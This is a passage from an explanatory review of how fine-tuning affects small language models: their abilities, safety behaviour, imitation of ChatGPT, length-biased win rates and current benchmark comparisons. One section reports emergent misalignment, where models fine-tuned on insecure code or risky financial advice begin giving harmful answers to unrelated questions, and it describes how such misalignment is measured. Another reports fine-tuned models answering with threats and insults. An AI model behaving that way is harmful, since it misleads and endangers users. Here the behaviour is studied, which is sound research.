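
The Phi and Qwen3 families were exceptions, with no negative range at any size tested. Amin attributes this to carefully selected training data, but acknowledges that other parts of the training also changed between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. On a related measure of the models' internal values, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.025 and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.830. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also scored 0.830, so the low score doesn't apply to the whole Qwen2.5 family.

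Better data could plausibly explain why a small model loses less ability in fine-tuning, but Amin didn't isolate its effect. Anthropic's models all used one recipe from 2021, so the size at which fine-tuning stopped reducing their abilities may not apply to current models. The only way to know how much ability a particular small model loses is to run the same tests before and after fine-tuning.

### Broad misconduct from narrow data

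Narrow training can also worsen a model's general behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues reported it later that year in models as small as half a billion parameters.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test for misalignment. The fine-tuned model answers eight harmless questions 50 times each at temperature 1, and an LLM judge scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

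The coherence rule matters most for small models because they produce more incoherent answers. Suppose a small and a large model each give 28 harmful but coherent answers out of 400, a misalignment rate of 7%. If 120 of the small model's answers were incoherent, those 28 make up 10% of its coherent answers. A misalignment rate for a half-billion-parameter model is hard to interpret without the share of incoherent outputs.

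Rao and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 alternately on risky and on sound financial advice. The risky advice made the model's answers to unrelated questions worse. About 40 examples of sound advice then seemed to repair the model, and further risky advice had little effect. However, the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could spoil the repaired model again, so the repair had seemed lasting largely because of the difference in length.

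The same study also used StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and found little change. A model can keep refusing harmful requests while giving worse answers to harmless ones, so testing only refusals would miss this problem. Newer work gives little information about small models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models of different sizes, but none has fewer than 4 billion parameters.

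### Telling a phrase from a policy or a value

Counting answers that begin with "I'm sorry" measures how often a model uses that phrase, and it can miss refusals worded differently. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) used an LLM judge for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 because pattern matching undercounted refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depended on each model's style.

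Pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording can show whether a model responds to the meaning of a request or only to its wording. A model that refuses to explain how to blow up either a house or a balloon has mostly learned to react to words. Rewording a request is another good test. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models to refuse harmful questions and others to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions. The models trained on questions obeyed harmful instructions more often, so part of what they had learned depended on the form of the sentence.

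Even a very small model may contain the information needed to recognize harm without using it to refuse. Bai and colleagues built a detector from the internal values of a 13-million-parameter model, using only ten harmful examples. Given one harmful and one ordinary conversation, it would rank the harmful one as more suspicious 86% of the time, though it may have picked up differences in style as well as in harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar separation between recognizing harm and refusing.

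The answers a model does give also need checking. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, after fine-tuning on Dolly, still refused many harmful prompts, but some of its answers contained threats and insults. Harmfulness also varied between models trained in nearly the same way, so measuring it takes more than one training run.

Asking a model about its values is a poor test of them. When Bianchi and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with a hateful claim, even the one trained without safety data usually gave a safe answer, but it often complied when told to write an argument for the claim. Honesty tests have a similar weakness. Askell and colleagues had models choose between pairs of written answers, and the models did best in the honesty category, although they often made things up in conversation. Training a model to abstain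 when it doesn't know a fact is easier to check, because the tester can compare its refusals with what the base model knew.

A stable value is the hardest to establish. PALMS showed that good conduct can carry over to new subjects, but Solaiman and Dennison didn't train the models further to see whether it lasted. In the experiment on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the researchers fine-tuned the official chat model on 2,000 school mathematics problems, then gave it 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. Someone who has taught a small model a value could test whether it lasts in the same way, replacing the harmful prompts with questions about that value.

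## How the outputs compare with those of larger assistants

Larger assistants write many of the answers used to fine-tune small models, so an obvious test is to compare the two models' answers. In early 2023, such comparisons suggested that open models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT, and LIMA's results against GPT-4 also looked encouraging. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether open models like these had gained ChatGPT's abilities or only its writing style.

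### Three base models trained to imitate ChatGPT

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion on ChatGPT conversations and answers that other people had already collected or posted online, mostly on ShareGPT. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, so LIMA, at 750,000 tokens, would be near the bottom of that range. The full collection had more than 80,000 examples, too many to count as a modest dataset.

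About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. These fine-tuned models stayed on task, whereas the base models had often failed to follow instructions.

Training on the broad collection of ChatGPT answers, however, didn't improve the models on any of three tests with right and wrong answers, and it sometimes made them worse. The tests were MMLU for general knowledge, HumanEval for programming, and Natural Questions for short factual questions. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15% and the 7-billion-parameter model from 17% to 10%. ChatGPT scored 31%, so both models fell further behind it.

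This drop doesn't prove that the models forgot facts, because Natural Questions is scored by exact match, and a chatty sentence that contains the right name can be marked wrong. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that the conversational training data conflicts with the format of the tests. But a format problem can't explain why the models showed no sign of new ability on any of the three tests.

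Adding more ChatGPT answers had little effect. The crowd workers' ratings soon levelled off, GPT-4's ratings stayed roughly flat, and the test scores stayed flat or fell. Moving to a larger base model raised all three measures. LLaMA was also four years newer than GPT-2 and had different pre-training data, so the models differed in more than size. Gudibande and colleagues treat size as a stand-in for the quality of the base model, and conclude that improving the base model helps far more than collecting more answers to imitate.

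### A fluent answer that is wrong throughout

One pair of answers in the paper responds to a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. REINFORCE tries out actions and makes those that led to a high total reward more likely. Because the total depends partly on luck, learning is slow and unstable. An actor-critic method adds a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, so the actor, which chooses the actions, can learn from whether an action did better than expected.

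ChatGPT's answer is mostly right, including the point that the critic reduces the variance of the updates. The best imitation model's answer has the same layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing paragraph that begins "Overall", but its content is wrong. According to one item, REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but standard REINFORCE has no critic. According to another, actor-critic methods learn "the policy and actor simultaneously", but the actor is the policy.

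A reader who knows reinforcement learning would reject this answer at once, but other readers would have little reason to prefer either answer, because both use the right vocabulary and sound equally confident.

### What an overall preference measures

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the imitation models matched ChatGPT's style. As a baseline, they also compared the style of two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

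| Measure | LLaMA base | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

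With the most training data, the imitation models agreed with ChatGPT on when to use a list almost as often as ChatGPT agreed with itself. They had fully picked up its authoritative tone after 20 million tokens. Their answers also became less toxic as the training data grew, so some of the style was worth copying. But a confident tone adds as much credibility to a wrong answer as to a right one, and the researchers found that crowd workers without expertise or much time often chose answers because they sounded correct. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the workers' ratings, so replacing people with an LLM judge didn't solve the problem.

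The choice of prompts can also hide a difference between models. Suppose that 80% of the prompts in a test are so easy that both models answer them well, and the judge in effect picks a winner at random. If the small model loses on the remaining 20%, it still has a win rate of 40%. A reader might conclude that it is only slightly weaker than its rival, even though it lost on every prompt where the answers differed in quality. Gudibande and colleagues left coding prompts out of their human comparison because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, but this also removed a kind of task where mistakes matter a great deal.

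### Win rates with length held equal

Length is the easiest of these biases to measure and correct. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measures and corrects it in AlpacaEval, a widely used test with 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with baseline answers from GPT-4 Turbo and estimates the probability that the model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

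The researchers fitted a formula to the judge's decisions. In slightly shortened form, it is

$$p(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left[\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right]$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the typical size of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the result for this model. The tanh function flattens out, so making a long answer even longer adds little. The last term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. Recalculating the win rate from the fitted formula with Δ set to zero estimates what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been equally long.

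An invented model has θ = −0.4 and φ = 1, and its answers are longer than the baseline's by exactly *s*. If we ignore the difficulty term, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the win rate is logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. With equal lengths the win rate is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model seemed better than the baseline only because its answers were longer.

To see how easily a model could exploit the bias, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows win rates as percentages.

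| Model | Detailed | Standard | Concise | Detailed, corrected | Standard, corrected | Concise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 64% or lowered it to 23%, depending on the sentence. The correction removed most of this effect. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. That improvement fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

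The correction worked less well for Alpaca, the model in the table most like a home-made fine-tune. Its win rate rose by half between the concise and detailed prompts, with or without the correction. Some of that rise may reflect real improvement, since a more detailed answer can be better.

Length control could also overstate the quality of a small model that gets stuck in loops. If its long answers lose because they repeat themselves, the formula may attribute the losses to length and then remove them. Dubois and colleagues anticipated that answers could be cut short on purpose to exploit the correction in the same way, and they limited the size of the length term to prevent it. They didn't test this limit on loops, so anyone using a corrected win rate for a small model should also count the answers that fail to finish. The correction doesn't account for layout, confidence or truth either,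 and it brings results closer to those of Chatbot Arena, which is itself a record of people's preferences.

### How much training current small models receive

Testing each ability separately avoids many of these problems, and developers now publish scores from such tests for most small models. The scores are much higher than Gudibande and colleagues' results would suggest, but these models received far more training than a small dataset provides.

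Liquid AI pre-trained its 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2.5 on 28 trillion tokens, or about 24,000 per parameter. The reasoning version then went through mid-training, SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, Liquid AI trained separate copies for mathematics, reasoning and tool use and repeatedly merged them, so the finished model combines 25 checkpoints.

In *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models*, Labonne (2026), who leads pre-training at Liquid AI, describes starting preference training, one of several stages, with about one million prompts. The model writes six answers to each, which gives about six million answers before any selection. The company also trained a model of only 350 million parameters on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter, and Labonne reports that performance was still improving.

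Models of the same size can perform differently depending on their training. Liquid AI tested several such models with greedy decoding on IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys exact constraints such as a minimum number of words. The ordinary instruction-tuned LFM2.5 scored 86%, Google's Gemma 3 1B 63% and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B 52%. On school mathematics, they scored 65%, 42% and 39%. All three are official chat models with roughly a billion parameters, so neither size nor instruction tuning alone explains the differences. Liquid AI chose and ran the tests, which may favour its own model.

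### A 4-billion-parameter model beside a 120-billion-parameter one

The model card for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B compares it with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, released in 2025. The larger model has about 30 times as many parameters but uses only about 5 billion of them for each token. The table gives percentages.

| Ability | Test | Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying common constraints | IFEval | 89.8 | 88.9 |
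| Obeying unusual constraints | IFBench | 59.2 | 69.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | MMLU-Pro | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA Diamond | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Competition mathematics | HMMT, February 2025 | 74.0 | 90.0 |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench v6 | 55.8 | 82.7 |
| Conversations with several turns | MultiChallenge | 49.0 | 45.3 |

Qwen3.5-4B scores about the same as GPT-OSS-120B on some tests and far lower on others. GPT-OSS-120B is itself much weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so on tests that still leave room for improvement, Qwen3.5-4B probably trails those assistants by more than the table shows.

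Liquid AI's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* compares five models, but the table leaves out the largest, Qwen3.5-9B. The "E2B" and "E4B" in the names of Google's Gemma 4 models refer to what Google calls effective parameters, and the models' total parameter counts are higher. Higher scores are better in every row, including the one with negative numbers.

| Test | LFM2.5, 2.6 billion | Gemma 4 E2B, 5.1 billion | Gemma 4 E4B, 8 billion | Qwen3.5-4B, 4.7 billion |
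|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (unusual constraints) | 59.2 | 34.1 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| Multi-IF (constraints over several turns) | 80.1 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 51.9 | 26.3 | 34.3 | 49.3 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | −29.5 | −74.5 | −49.0 | −54.3 |

### Format and constraints

Small models come closest to large ones in format. The imitation models of 2023 had already learned ChatGPT's layout, and on IFEval a current 4-billion-parameter model matches a 120-billion-parameter one. But IFEval has been public since 2023, and developers can easily write training examples like it. IFBench uses constraints that models are less likely to have been trained on, and the small model scores about 10 points lower than the large one on it.

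The gap between Qwen's IFBench scores for a small model and a large one is uncertain, because it is smaller than the difference between two companies' scores for the same model. Qwen gives Qwen3.5-4B a score of 59.2, and Liquid AI gives it 48.4. Different prompts, decoding settings or length limits could account for this difference, so scores from separate tables can't support a claim that one model beats another by a few points.

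### Factual accuracy

Small models are weakest at recalling facts. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B correctly answered 12.8% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, the company's own test of factual recall. Its hallucination rate was 80%, which means that it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 80% of the questions it didn't get right. Out of 100 questions, it would get about 13 right, get 70 wrong and decline 17.

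The main score on this test is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which gives −57 for Qwen3.5-4B. All five models in Liquid AI's comparison scored below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The 2.6-billion-parameter LFM2.5 scored best of the five, but it's impossible to tell from the score alone whether it knew more or declined more often.

A model can score 79% on MMLU-Pro and still recall very little, because the test supplies the possible answers and a model that reasons at length can rule some of them out. Recalling a name or a date without any options depends much more on what the model has stored. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation couldn't supply this ability, and three more years of progress in training haven't removed the limit. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 12.8%, against 12.7% for the previous Qwen model of its size,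 even though the score on Artificial Analysis's overall index of ability rose from 18 to 27. Liquid AI advises against using its 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model for tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

### Reasoning over many steps

Writing out its reasoning made LFM2.5 much better at mathematics. The reasoning version scored 88% on a set of 500 problems, compared with 63% for the ordinary version of the same size, and 32% on AIME 2025, compared with 14%. It did no better on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, scoring 38% against 39%. It may have lacked the knowledge to reason from.

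Small models trail larger ones most clearly on hard problems. Qwen3.5-4B was 16 points behind GPT-OSS-120B on the HMMT competition and 27 points behind on programming. A mistake in one step of a long solution usually invalidates the rest, so a small difference in reliability grows with the number of steps. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97% of the time, the first completes a 30-step solution 74% of the time and the second 40%.

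The small model also generates more text to get its results. In Artificial Analysis's index tests, Qwen3.5-4B generated about 240 million output tokens, compared with 69 million for GPT-5.1 and 57 million for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each token costs much less to produce with a small model, but the user still has to wait for all the tokens in an answer.

### Several turns and finishing

On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of earlier instructions and information in a conversation, Qwen3.5-4B scored slightly higher than GPT-OSS-120B. Both failed on about half of the conversations, so the result partly reflects how poorly the larger model did. On Multi-IF, another test of long conversations, Qwen3.5-4B had the lowest score of the models in Liquid AI's results, with 56% compared with 80% for the best model.

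Most small datasets consist of single questions and answers, so a model trained on them isn't trained to use what the user wrote earlier in a conversation. Comparisons that use only single prompts, such as AlpacaEval and the one by Gudibande and colleagues, can't reveal this problem.

Small models also fail to finish their answers more often than large ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3, for example, looped far more often than its teacher. Labonne reports that the 800-million-parameter Qwen3.5 loops more than 50% of the time when it reasons about difficult tasks. Labonne works for a competitor and doesn't specify the prompts or the decoding settings, so the figure is only a rough indication.

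Developers' recommended settings suggest that repetition remains a problem in finished models. For most uses of Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen recommends subtracting 1.5 from the score of every token that has already appeared. Hewitt and colleagues subtracted the same amount in a rule they wrote by hand for a Llama 2 model that had not been instruction-tuned. Liquid AI trained its 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model not to loop, and recommends a temperature of 0.05 and only a weak repetition penalty. Anyone comparing a small model with a large assistant should use the recommended settings for both and report what share of each model's answers ended properly.

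### Independent rankings in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* ranks open models with up to 4 billion parameters by a single score based on many tests, including long tasks that require tools. K2 Horizon, with 3.7 billion parameters, comes first with 242 points. MiniCPM5-2B has 221, LFM3-1.7B has 216, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has 177 and the 2.6-billion-parameter LFM2.5 has 171.

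Liquid AI's own table puts LFM2.5 ahead of the larger Qwen3.5-4B on all four tests listed above, while the independent ranking puts it slightly behind a smaller Qwen3.5 model. Both can be right because the two sources used different tests, but developers publish the tests that matter most for their own product.

The ranking also shows that the training of small models is improving quickly. According to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), the 1.7-billion-parameter LFM3 does better than LFM2.5-2.6B with 35% fewer parameters, and independent scores support this. LFM3 was pre-trained on 22 trillion tokens and has a new design. Someone with a few thousand examples and an older base model can't realistically expect to match the leading small models, including K2 Horizon, which had a 250-billion-token SFT stage.

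### When a small model can match a large one

A small model compares better with larger assistants on a narrow task, because it doesn't have to be good at everything. Labonne recommends choosing as narrow a target as possible for SFT, such as teaching a model to call one particular function. Many such tasks need little stored knowledge. A model that extracts dates from contracts, for instance, finds the dates in the prompt and always answers in the same form. For other tasks, search tools can help by letting the model look up facts instead of remembering them.

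Gudibande and colleagues also tested narrow training on the same LLaMA models that had gained nothing from broad imitation. They took ten questions from Natural Questions, such as how many episodes are in a certain season of a cartoon, and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar questions with answers of a few words. They fine-tuned the models on these alone. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly.

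| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 narrow questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on the narrow dataset closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger model and ChatGPT, and 5 of the 14 points between the smaller model and ChatGPT. The narrow dataset was modest in size, and a much larger general dataset did not produce these gains.

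Neither model quite matched ChatGPT, and both are above the 4-billion-parameter limit for a small model. The smaller of the two closed less of the gap, which suggests that a base model of 1 or 2 billion parameters from the same period would have closed even less. The gain may not come from new knowledge. The tests included no worked examples, so the base models had no indication of what kind of answer was expected, while the narrow training taught them to reply with a bare name or number.

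The evidence that a small model can match a larger one is clearer at 4 billion parameters, though the training data in this case was not small. TAU2-Bench tests whether a model can use a company's tools and follow its rules in simulated customer-service conversations. Qwen reports scores of 79.9% for Qwen3.5-4B, 79.1% for the 9-billion-parameter version and 57.4% for an older Qwen model with 80 billion parameters. The older model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, and the newer ones had extensive reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools. So on this kind of work, suitable training made up for a large difference in total size.

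Anyone who wants to show that a fine-tuned small model matches a large assistant on their own task needs a big enough test. If two models each get about 90% of 100 questions right, chance alone can easily put them 8 points apart. With 1,000 questions, that gap falls to less than 3 points. The test should also include the awkward cases that the training data left out, because the large assistant's broader training is most likely to help there.
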